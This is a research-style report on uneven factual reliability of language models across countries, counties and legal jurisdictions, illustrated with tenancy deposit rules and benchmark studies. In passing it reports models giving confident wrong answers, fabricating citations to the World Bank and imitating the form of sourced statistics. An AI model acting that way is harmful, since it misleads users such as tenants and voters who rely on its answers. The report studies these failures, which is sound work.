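# Uneven factual reliability across regions and jurisdictions in language models

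## What it means for a model to be reliable about a place

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, including answers to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Their answers are more accurate about some places than others, even on ordinary questions.

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and wants to know how long the landlord may keep the security deposit. If the flat is in California, the answer is easy to find. According to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, the landlord has 21 days to return the whole deposit, or to return part of it with an itemised statement of deductions. The rule is also in section 1950.5 of the state's Civil Code, and the state's Department of Real Estate covers deposits in a handbook. Law firms, tenants' groups and people on forums have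 presumably repeated the 21-day limit thousands of times.

If the flat is in Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, a model has far less text to learn from. The *Tenancy Act of Bhutan 2015* caps the deposit at two months' rent, and an owner who fails to refund it owes the tenant compensation of 24% a year on top. The Act requires the owner to refund the deposit "as specified in the tenancy agreement" but sets no number of days. Going by the Act alone, the right answer is to check the contract, but a model that has learned the Californian pattern may well give a number of days anyway.

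A model is reliable about a place to the extent that its factual statements about that place are true when the user asks. Time matters because laws change. Test writers often deal with this by putting dates in the question. For example, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a set of test questions whose answers are lists of facts, includes a question about which branches of a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024, so that the answer key does not go out of date. A tenant asking about a deposit, however, wants the current law.

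In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested three leading models in late 2024 and found errors about the law in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles and 61% of those for Sydney. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these error rates are dated. But Sydney is a rich, English-speaking city of about five million people, so it must be nowhere near the worst case.

The people who ask such questions often have nobody else to ask. Curran and colleagues cite surveys from Czechia, the United Kingdom and California in which ordinary people turn to chatbots for personal legal matters. Chatbots appeal to them because they cost little or nothing and fit their answers to the details somebody types in. A voter who wants to know when registration closes depends on the same ability, as does a compliance officer who needs the notice period for dismissing staff in eleven countries.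 The compliance officer can probably pay a local lawyer to check the answer, but a tenant usually can't, and a plausible wrong answer may leave that tenant worse off than no answer.

### The place, the language and the user

Discussions of this subject often conflate the place a question is about, the language of the question and the location of the user. If a Bhutanese nurse working in Perth, Australia, asks in English about the deposit on a flat in Thimphu, Bhutan's capital, the correct deposit rule is Bhutan's, regardless of the question's language or the nurse's location.

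Language could explain a model's errors about Bhutan, since the national language is Dzongkha and models are trained on little text in it. The Northwest Territories, a sparsely populated part of northern Canada, are a better comparison with California because the local statute is in English and the question probably is too. In a tenancy ruling from the Northwest Territories Department of Justice, the rental officer quotes the statute, which requires a landlord to return the deposit within 10 days after the tenant leaves. If a model gives California's 21 days for Yellowknife, the territorial capital, weak command of the language cannot be the reason.

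The language of a question doesn't identify a place either. French is an official language in 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026, *Location Not Found*), so a question in French about when the tax year begins has many right answers. The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?", asked in English, also depends on the country.

Language can also matter within the law. Bhutan's Act has Dzongkha and English texts, and under section 127 the Dzongkha text prevails wherever they differ in meaning. A model could therefore interpret the English text correctly and still get a point of Bhutanese law wrong. But the rule is a fact about Bhutan, so a person asking in English needs it as much as a person asking in Dzongkha.

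A model can't directly detect where a user is. It has only the words of the question and whatever else the application passes along, perhaps a country setting. Most people ask about the place where they live, which is probably why writers so easily confuse the user's location with the place in the question. Curran and colleagues warn that the quality of legal information may depend on where users live, but they varied the city in the question. Somebody in Oslo who sent the same prompt about Sydney would presumably have received much the same answer.

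Varying place and language separately makes test results easier to interpret. If a test asks about California in English and about Bhutan in Dzongkha, a low score for Bhutan could reflect the model's weaker knowledge of Bhutan or its weaker command of Dzongkha.

### What a model stores and what it looks up

Closed-book recall means answering from what the model learned in training, with no search and no supplied documents. Retrieval means fetching documents from the web or a database for the model to read before it answers. With retrieval, a model can find the 21-day figure in the California guide.

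A model may be good at using a document but poor at recalling its contents. To separate the two abilities, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked a model questions without any source, then asked them again with the Wikipedia page that contains the answer. A model that succeeds only with the page can evidently understand the question and organise the facts, but either hadn't stored them or couldn't recall them.

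How much a model has stored about a place depends partly on documentation density, the amount of training text that states facts about a given place or law. A place with little such text is thinly documented. Density is different from availability. Bhutan's Act is on the parliament's website, complete and in English, where any search tool can fetch it, but one copy of one statute adds very little to density compared with the many guides, articles and forum threads about deposits in California. Density can also vary a great deal within one jurisdiction. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own body of law, whether a country, a US state or a city with its own ordinances. California's deposit rule and the parking rules of a small Californian town both apply in California, but surely far more people have written about the deposit rule. Because the companies behind the leading closed models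 do not publish their training data, outsiders can rarely measure density directly and instead use proxies such as population.

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. An example would be "Under Bhutan's Tenancy Act, landlords must return the deposit within 21 days." Some errors are harder to classify. When Curran and colleagues asked models how soon a landlord in Los Angeles must return a deposit, one response gave the correct 21 days but cited the wrong subsection of the Civil Code. They marked this as a minor hallucination. The answer is good enough for a tenant, but a lawyer who copied the citation into a court filing would be citing the wrong provision.

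A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of hallucinating, by replying "I don't know" or "no such provision exists." The first reply is about the model's own knowledge and is nearly always safe, though not much help. The second is a claim about the law, and a model needs real knowledge to make it correctly. For example, "The Act sets no deadline" is true of Bhutanese law, but the same statement about California would be false. Good answer keys count such claims as correct when they are true. Mor-Lan and colleagues, for instance, ask who a country's first president was, and for a country that has never had a president, the correct answer is that the question doesn't apply.

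Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that states 90% confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets about ninety right is well calibrated on those questions, but it may be poorly calibrated on others. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on a hundred questions about Californian law and a hundred about Bhutanese law, but get ninety right for California and fifty for Bhutan. Users asking about Bhutanese law would see the same figure in the same assured prose as users asking about Californian law, but for them it would be badly misleading.

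### Three ways to the same wrong answer

Suppose a model tells the tenant in Thimphu that the landlord has 21 days. Several faults could produce that answer, and they need different fixes.

The model may never have stored the Bhutanese rule. In that case, when asked for a deadline, it gives one typical of tenancy laws in general, such as 21 days. The remedy is more training text about Bhutan or retrieval of the rule when the question is asked. If neither is available, the model should decline to answer.

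A model may also have stored the right rule but answer for the wrong place. This is a particular risk when the question names no place, as in "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?", because the model then has to fill in a default jurisdiction, the country or legal system it uses when the user gives none. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish what a model is able to answer from what it takes a question to be about. In their example, a model has stored the legal drinking age in Indonesia but falls back on American norms when somebody asks in Indonesian. More training text about Indonesian law would do little for such a model, since it has already stored the fact. It needs to settle the place before it answers, by asking the user or by stating which country its answer applies to. Users can help by naming the place themselves.

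The remaining possibility is that the model searched, but read a wrong source or found none. The Parliament of Bhutan's *The Tenancy Act of the Kingdom of Bhutan* (2004) is on the same website as the 2015 Act that repealed it, so a search can easily return the older text. Even the current Act may not be enough. Bhutan's Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport has told landlords and tenants to follow both the 2015 Act and a set of Tenancy Rules and Regulations from 2021, so a model that finds only the Act may still miss a detail. To fix these problems in the search step, the system has to check which jurisdiction a document covers, whether it is still in force and whether other rules supplement it, and the model has to report when it finds nothing suitable.

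The tenant sees "21 days" whatever the cause, so finding the cause requires changing the question and comparing the answers. With search off, a tester can first add "in Bhutan" to the question. If the answer becomes correct, the model had the fact but was answering for another place. If it stays wrong, the tester can paste in the relevant section of the Act. A correct answer then suggests that the fact was missing from closed-book recall. If the model answers incorrectly with search on but correctly when given the current documents, the search caused the error. These causes will often occur together. For example, a model that has stored almost nothing about Bhutanese tenancy law is probably also worse at detecting that a statute it retrieved is out of date.

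### Missing knowledge and prejudice

Models can also treat places unequally in how they judge the people who live there, which should be considered separately from factual reliability. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of locations around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. The ratings covered measurable things, such as population density and rainfall, as well as the intelligence, morality and attractiveness of residents. When rating residents, the models tended to give lower scores to poorer regions, including most of Africa.

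Manvi and colleagues treat errors on the measurable topics as misrepresentation and the pattern on the sensitive ones as stereotype. A model's figure for a district's population density can be checked against a census, but nothing can show how moral the district is. Under their scoring, a model without prejudice would give every location the same rating, rate at random, or refuse to rate. That standard fails for deposits, because a model that gave 21 days for every jurisdiction would treat them all alike but be wrong about the Northwest Territories and Bhutan.

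Factual errors about a place and prejudice against it may both come from the same lopsided training text, and one model can easily have both, but they are different problems. A model with no contempt for Bhutan can still get its tenancy law wrong, and no amount of knowledge about Bhutanese statutes would justify giving Thimphu a morality score. This report is about factual reliability, which covers deposit rules and population figures but not morality scores.

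Some questions about places can't be judged on factual accuracy alone. *The Silicon Gaze*, an audit of ChatGPT, included the questions "Where are people more beautiful?" and "Which country is safer?", according to a University of Kentucky summary. The question about beauty has no correct answer. On safety, a model can be right or wrong about homicide rates and road deaths, but combining them into a single verdict requires judgement.

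## How accuracy differs between countries and within them

Researchers who compare accuracy between countries often ask models for official statistics such as homicide rates and road deaths. Nearly every country publishes these figures, so researchers can ask the same question and change only the country.

Most later work on the subject cites *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024). It tested 20 language models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on 11 national statistics collected by the World Bank. These included population, GDP, unemployment, maternal deaths, women's share of parliamentary seats and carbon dioxide emissions per person. On average, about 202 countries had data for each statistic, which made 2,225 questions per model. Every prompt contained an instruction to reply with only a number, a worked example about Switzerland and then the question. The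 correct answer was the average of the World Bank's figures for the previous three years.

Each answer received an error score of |a − b| / max(a, b), where a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's. A perfect answer scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as the two numbers move apart. If a country has 10 million people, answers of 8 million and 12.5 million both score 0.2.

Averaged over all models and statistics, the error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It also rose steadily from 0.346 for the World Bank's high-income group to 0.480 for its low-income group. Differences between individual countries were larger, and the highest error was nearly three times the lowest. The 15 countries with the lowest error were all high-income and 13 were European, while the 15 with the highest error were all low-income.

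The World Bank's "North America" consists of Bermuda, Canada and the United States, so that average depends on three countries. Europe and Central Asia is a more reliable comparison because it includes more than fifty countries, and its error was almost the same, at 0.321.

Any way of sorting countries into groups will produce some gap between the best and worst groups by chance. Moayeri and colleagues measured this by sorting the countries into random groups ten times. For nearly every model, the real gaps between regions and between income groups were far larger than the random ones. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions, and 16 had a gap that large between income groups. Sub-Saharan Africa was the worst region for 75% of the models, so the pattern can't be due to a few bad models.

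### How much of the WorldBench gap is real

The same absolute error produces a larger relative error when the numbers are small. Suppose a very poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2. The relative error is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If a rich country emits 15 tonnes per person and the model answers 14.9, the relative error is 0.1/15, or about 0.007. Being off by 0.1 tonnes therefore counts as a serious failure for the poor country and a nearly perfect answer for the rich one.

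This could explain at most roughly a third of the gap in average error, because emissions are only one of eleven statistics. If every poor country scored 0.5 on emissions and every rich one 0.007, the difference would add about 0.045 to the gap. The actual gap was 0.145 between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.134 between the richest and poorest income groups. Explaining all of it would take about three such statistics, all skewed in the same direction.

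When Moayeri and colleagues looked at each statistic separately, error nearly always rose as income fell. If the formula were behind the gap, rich countries should do worse on maternal deaths and renewable energy, because their values for both tend to be lower. Maternal deaths are rare in rich countries, where a guess of 10 per 100,000 for a true value of 5 gives an error of 0.5, and renewable energy tends to make up a smaller share of consumption there than in poor countries.

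Electricity access causes a different problem, because the same question is much easier for some countries than for others. In rich countries practically everybody has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" for Denmark without having stored anything about Danish electricity. In poor countries the figure varies widely, so the model needs to have stored the figure for each country.

The worked example in the prompt matters more than any of this. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open-source models, replacing Switzerland in the example with Colombia and then Mali.

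| Country in the example | North America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Gap | High income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

With Mali as the example in the prompt, the gap is about half as large between the two regions and less than half as large between income groups, though the paper describes it as slightly smaller. This is probably because a model that doesn't know a country's figure guesses close to the number in the prompt. Swiss figures are decent guesses for Norway but poor ones for Niger, and the reverse is true of Malian figures. With Mali as the example, the Middle East and North Africa replaced Sub-Saharan Africa as the region with the highest error, but the order of the income groups did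 not change. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore looks real, but its size depends a good deal on the prompt, and the "one and a half times" figure comes from a prompt that mentions Switzerland.

Other checks suggest that the gap is real. Naming a year in the question made little difference. The gap widened when measured by medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect. Excluding GPT-4, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa.

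The averages also leave out the 11.1% of answers from which the researchers' program could not extract a number. The researchers checked 450 of these by hand and found that 85% contained no usable number, because the model had declined to answer or had produced gibberish. If models failed to give a number more often for poor countries, they were less useful there than the averages suggest, but perhaps also less misleading.

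Neither a country's population nor its GDP correlated well with model error. The correlations were −0.14 for population and −0.19 for GDP, where −1 would mean that error falls in perfect step with size. GDP per worker had a somewhat stronger correlation, at −0.40. Wealth per person seems to be more informative than size, though it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Warning signs and web search

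Moayeri and colleagues tested two signs that might help a user tell which of these answers are wrong. One was self-consistency, or how closely a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. They asked each question five times and compared the spread of the answers with the error. The correlation was 0.75 for population, so widely scattered answers were a good warning of error. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 for most statistics and near zero for GDP per worker. Asking again is easy, but it doesn't reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong number each time.

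Although the prompt asked only for a number, models sometimes added a source, and 650 answers cited the World Bank. The answer key was the World Bank's own data, so the researchers could check these citations. The mean error of these answers was 0.465, no better than that of answers without a citation, and one cited figure was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten. The models had learned to imitate the form of a sourced statistic, and a reader who trusted a figure more because of its citation would have been misled.

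One model in the test, Cohere's Command, ran both with and without web search. Search reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping would give. The gap between regions remained at 0.1 or more. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and from questions very well suited to search, because the World Bank publishes the same table, in English, for nearly every country.

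### Events and AI policy

Official statistics are a narrow kind of knowledge. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked models about notable events instead. They collected the news articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of events for 22 countries and for the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote questions and answers from these articles, and nine models answered the 17,370 questions in English. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and it agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

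For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some of the events happened after the models' training ended, so Almeida and colleagues repeated the comparison using only events before 2023. Nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40. All these questions were in English, so the models' command of other languages can't explain the difference. Translating the questions into the local language changed accuracy by less than 3% on average in 10 of 16 countries, but it greatly reduced accuracy in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

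The figures for individual countries are uncertain. Only 31 of the English questions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023, so the margin of error is up to 18 points either way. The questions also aren't matched for difficulty. Wikipedia's lists contained 3,843 events for the United States and 185 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the American questions presumably include many minor events while the Congolese ones cover mostly major ones. That should have made the Congolese questions easier, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

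Almeida and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.73) between accuracy and GDP, and hardly any between accuracy and population. The GDP result seems to contradict WorldBench, but the two studies measured correlation differently. Almeida and colleagues calculated the 0.73 from countries' rank order. WorldBench measured how well the points fit a straight line, and on that measure a few very large economies can easily hide a trend among the other two hundred countries. When Almeida and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of GDP, which reduces the influence of the largest economies, the correlation in English was 0.56.

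Two audits from 2026 tested language models on countries' AI policies and industries, and their results need more caution. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) put 1,704 questions about 213 countries to Llama-3 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The questions covered eight measures, such as AI patents and private investment in AI. Hung counted an answer as factual if it contained a number or a stated fact, without checking whether it was correct. By this definition, 11.4% of the answers were factual, and Hung described their distribution as evidence that the model has less knowledge of poorer countries. Hung also asked for values from 2025, which the model could not have learned because it was trained earlier.

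With eight questions per country, the audit's rankings are mostly noise. Angola is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most "factual" answers. The audit measures how readily one small model produces a number, not whether the number is accurate.

Hung's follow-up, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), fixed these faults by using four much larger models, questions about the years 2010 to 2023 and an answer key. A number within 10% of the true value counted as correct. Of 35,880 answers, 27.4% were correct and 71.8% were wrong numbers. Fewer than 0.1% were refusals, so users would have had almost no warning of the errors.

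The continents ranked in the reverse of the order Hung expected. Africa came first with 35.1% correct, followed by the Americas, Asia, Europe (24.4%) and Oceania (23.5%).

Hung gives two reasons for doubting that models really know more about Africa. One is that a 10% margin favours small values, since an answer of 40 publications passes when the true value is 44, but 12,000 fails when the true value is 15,000. This isn't convincing, because the first answer is wrong by 9% and the second by 20%. A percentage margin is equally strict at every size except for very small counts, where it is stricter, since an answer of 4 fails when the true value is 3.

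The other, much stronger reason is that the data set has different statistics for different countries. Figures for the computing power used to train AI models exist almost only for rich countries, so questions about them were mostly about places like Europe and the United States. These questions were very hard: the four models were right just 1.8% of the time on computing power and model size. Africa still comes out ahead after Hung's statistical model adjusts for broad themes, but questions within a theme can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, one question asks how many AI-related bills a country enacted in 2023. The answer for most countries is presumably zero, which a model can guess without knowing anything about them.

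Hung's result shows how easily the choice of questions can reverse a ranking, but it is weak evidence against the usual one. On questions with list answers, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found the lowest scores for Africa and Asia, though South America did about as well as North America and Europe. A country's wealth doesn't always predict accuracy. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026), a test of regional vocabulary, models scored highest for Spain and near the lowest for Equatorial Guinea and Chile, even though Chile is a high-income country.

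### Counties, cities and the countryside

National figures can hide large differences within a country. Models do well on the United States in nearly every comparison above, but those tests did not measure accuracy for each county separately.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. About two-fifths are based on census data and similar statistics, and the rest on local newspapers and local Reddit forums. One question is what year a monitoring programme began tracking Sperry Glacier in Montana (the answer is 2005). Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5% of the non-numerical questions correctly but only 12.8% of the numerical ones. GPT-4.1 answered 47.0% and 6.2% correctly.

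The numerical scores look very poor partly because the marking was strict. An answer had to be within 2% of the true value, so if the average commute in a county takes 25 minutes, "26 minutes" is wrong. WorldBench would have scored the same answer at 0.04, which is nearly perfect. That answer is accurate enough for someone choosing where to live, but strict marking is right for filing deadlines and tax rates, where a near miss is no use.

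Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen3 family, a model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) scored 27.3% on the non-numerical questions, and one with 14 billion scored 27.5%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the design of current models is unsuited to local knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the training text contained few of these facts, so a larger model would have had little more to learn.

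Web search had mixed effects. When GPT-4.1 could search, its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.6% on the non-numerical questions but rose from 6.2% to 15.5% on the numerical ones. In Gao and colleagues' results, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's non-numerical accuracy by 4.3 points, from 52.5% to 56.8%, and did not change its numerical accuracy. They report a non-numerical gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and search tools have changed since.

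*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compares models' accuracy about urban and rural areas, using more than 12,000 questions from the same kinds of source as LocalBench. Models were clearly more accurate about urban areas on questions from local news. On questions from social media, they were less accurate about densely populated places, which the researchers attribute to slang and the complexity of the conversations. LocalBench can't be used for this comparison because Gao and colleagues report accuracy for all counties together, although they drew equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural counties for the census questions.

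The news result is more relevant to someone who needs a fact about local government, because newspapers report council decisions, school closures and new ordinances. The social media result may reflect how hard the questions were more than differences between the places. A large city's forum can have long threads about a single street corner, and most people in the city would also find a question drawn from such a thread hard.

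It is not yet known whether models are less accurate about poorer counties than richer ones. WorldBench and TiEBe link accuracy to wealth across countries, but the same pattern may not hold within a country. A poor district of a large city, for example, may get far more newspaper coverage than a rich farming county. LocalBench includes census data that would allow the comparison but does not report it. Both studies of local knowledge also cover only the United States. Models probably do much worse on local facts in countries with fewer newspapers and forums online, but US results can't show the size of the gap.

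### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The best country-by-country test of recent models is *NaijaFacts* (2026), by Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues. Statisticians and native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, such as the fertility rate in a given year. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took the correct answers from each country's official statistics. They asked every question in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria, to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the language.

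In English, eight models averaged about 50% accuracy on questions about the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% for the two rich countries but only 28% or 29% for Nigeria. Switching the country from the United States or United Kingdom to Nigeria lowered accuracy by 30 points, while switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yorùbá lowered it by 9.

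The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a single survey report, while the American answers are spread over more sources. A model that had memorised that report would have done very well, so the 20% score is a poor estimate of how much models know about Nigerian statistics in general. Refusals also counted as wrong, so the score does not mean that 80% of the models' answers were hallucinations.

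Afolabi and colleagues then tested their best-performing frontier model in English on 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. It scored 26% on statistics, close to the Nigerian figure, which suggests that the survey report does not fully explain the low Nigerian score. But it scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, so a leading model now usually answers ordinary questions about an African country's politics correctly.

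In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, multiple-choice questions about roughly 2,000 companies on 15 stock indices from Ghana to Japan. Without documents to read, every model did better on companies in large, English-dominant markets, even after the researchers adjusted for company size. Larger models were generally more accurate everywhere, but the same markets remained difficult. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), every chatbot did worst on the Hindi news questions, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% and GPT-5 scored 75.4%. Those questions differed from the others in both region and language, so the lower scores can't be attributed to either one alone.

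Whether the accuracy gap between countries has narrowed depends partly on how it is measured. If the share of wrong answers falls from 60% to 15% for one country and from 40% to 5% for another, the difference halves from 20 percentage points to 10, but the first country's error rate rises from 1.5 times the second's to 3 times.

None of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2026 on the same questions, and WorldBench's error scores can't be converted into percentages of correct answers, so the trend can't be measured directly. The NaijaFacts results do allow a comparison of weaker and stronger models on the same questions. The three strongest models had a gap of 37 to 51 points between Nigeria and the two rich countries. The published averages imply a gap of only about 17 to 25 points for the other five, two of which are small models adapted to Nigerian languages. These five had low accuracy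 on all three countries. The relative gap was also larger for the strongest models, which were wrong two to three times as often about Nigeria as about the rich countries, compared with about 1.3 times for the weaker ones.

On official statistics, better models have learned a great deal about rich countries and much less about Nigeria, and the gap has probably widened in both absolute and relative terms. On well-known facts, the absolute gap must be small, at least for the best models. If a model gets 98% of questions about African politics right, its score on comparable American questions can be at most two percentage points higher. The relative gap could still be large. A model that gets 2% of African questions and 0.5% of American ones wrong has four times the error rate on Africa, and measuring such a difference would take thousands of questions about each region.

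## How the amount of training text affects accuracy

The simplest explanation for these gaps is that models train on much more text about some places than about others. There is good evidence for this, including experiments in which researchers changed the training text and compared the resulting models. But it doesn't explain everything. In particular, the best recent models have probably stored many rare facts that they fail to produce when asked.

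### How a model learns a fact from text

Most of the facts a model stores come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a chatbot.

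Suppose the training text includes the sentence "In the Northwest Territories, a landlord must return the deposit within 10 days." The model may at first give more probability to 14, 21 or 30, which are common in other tenancy laws. Training on the sentence makes 10 slightly more probable. But later text, including much about deposits in California, changes the same parameters and can undo this adjustment unless the territorial rule comes up again.

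In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured how long a model retains the effect of seeing a passage once in training. They trained eight sets of small models (124 million parameters). The models in each set were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when each received a different short passage. Fifty steps later, each model predicted its own passage better than a model that had received another one. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Because 98% of training came after the passage, a fact that appears later may last better.

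*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that seeing a document once left a lasting trace in OLMo 2, a model with published training text. In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of documents, the model had improved more on the document it had seen once than on a matching one it had not seen. But the average effect was only 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more likely. A model that gave "10 days" a probability of 5% would then give it 5.1%. That difference may be enough to show that the model saw a text, but it would hardly ever change an answer.

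Models are more likely to learn a fact that appears many times in their training text. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) invented biographies for 20,000 people and mixed them into ordinary web text, with some people appearing once and others up to 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100. These models had only about 40 million parameters, and larger ones presumably need fewer repetitions. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also describes a threshold frequency for learning facts and reports that this threshold follows a power law in model size.

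Lu and Zhang mainly studied a cheaper way of training that stores numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. With this method, facts had to appear about 1.5 times as often in web text for the model to learn them, but the model's average prediction error rose by only 2%. Developers usually judge such methods by average error, so they could adopt one to save money without noticing that the model had learned fewer facts about thinly documented places.

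The order in which the text states a fact also matters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested recall of facts in the order Wikipedia gives them and in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

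California's 21-day deadline for returning a tenant's deposit probably appears in training text in every order a tenant could need: as a statute, as a forum question with an answer, and as advice that starts from the 21 days and explains what they are for. The Northwest Territories' rule has far fewer chances to appear in each form. A model would therefore probably learn less from a hundred copies of the same statute than from a hundred different documents that mention the rule.

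### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) linked models' accuracy on factual questions to the number of training documents that mention both the main subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used two large sets of questions and models with public training text, such as BLOOM.

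The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, accuracy clearly rose with the count. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

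Accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of the count. If the same holds for places, going from 10 documents to 100 would help a thinly documented place about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 would help a well-documented one, with a hundredth of the added text.

Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for models' lower accuracy on questions about rare facts, because people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on these questions. To test the effect of training text directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. They then sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

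One experiment compared a model trained on all the relevant documents with a second model trained on none of them. Both did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that had many. Training on relevant documents therefore causes at least part of a model's accuracy. The experiment didn't test amounts in between, so it can't show how much more accurate a model would be about a place if the number of documents about it rose from 50 to 500.

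In one of the paper's smaller findings, when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. So thousands of travel articles about Bhutan's monasteries probably do very little to improve a model's answers about Bhutanese deposits.

Across five collections of training text, including several web crawls and Wikipedia, facts that were rare in one tended to be rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another general web crawl would therefore mostly repeat the existing imbalance. To improve accuracy about a thinly documented place, developers would have to look for text about that place specifically.

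When a model's training text is secret, researchers need a substitute for these counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) turned facts from Wikidata, a free database, into questions and used each subject's popularity to estimate how often the web discusses it. Accuracy was highly correlated with this estimate, according to Kandpal and colleagues. Popularity is easy to obtain for any model, but it measures public interest in a subject, not how often text states a particular fact about it.

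Later work has confirmed the basic relationship in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. In their main analysis, of 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of academic works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family.

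This is only a correlation, and the task may make it look stronger than it is. Some of the topics had fewer than 50 academic works. A model asked for ten real references on such a topic has far fewer to choose from than on a topic with a million works, so it would do worse even if it had learned each work equally well.

*LMEnt* (2025), which counts facts in training text more precisely than earlier work, reports that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. *MemoReason* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often names appear in OLMo 3's training text and how much the model's accuracy falls when invented names replace them. But that test averaged the counts of all names in a document, and Kandpal and colleagues had already shown that mentions of one name are a poor measure of whether a model has seen a particular fact.

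### Whether models have room for every place

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training models on generated biographies of invented people. The models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

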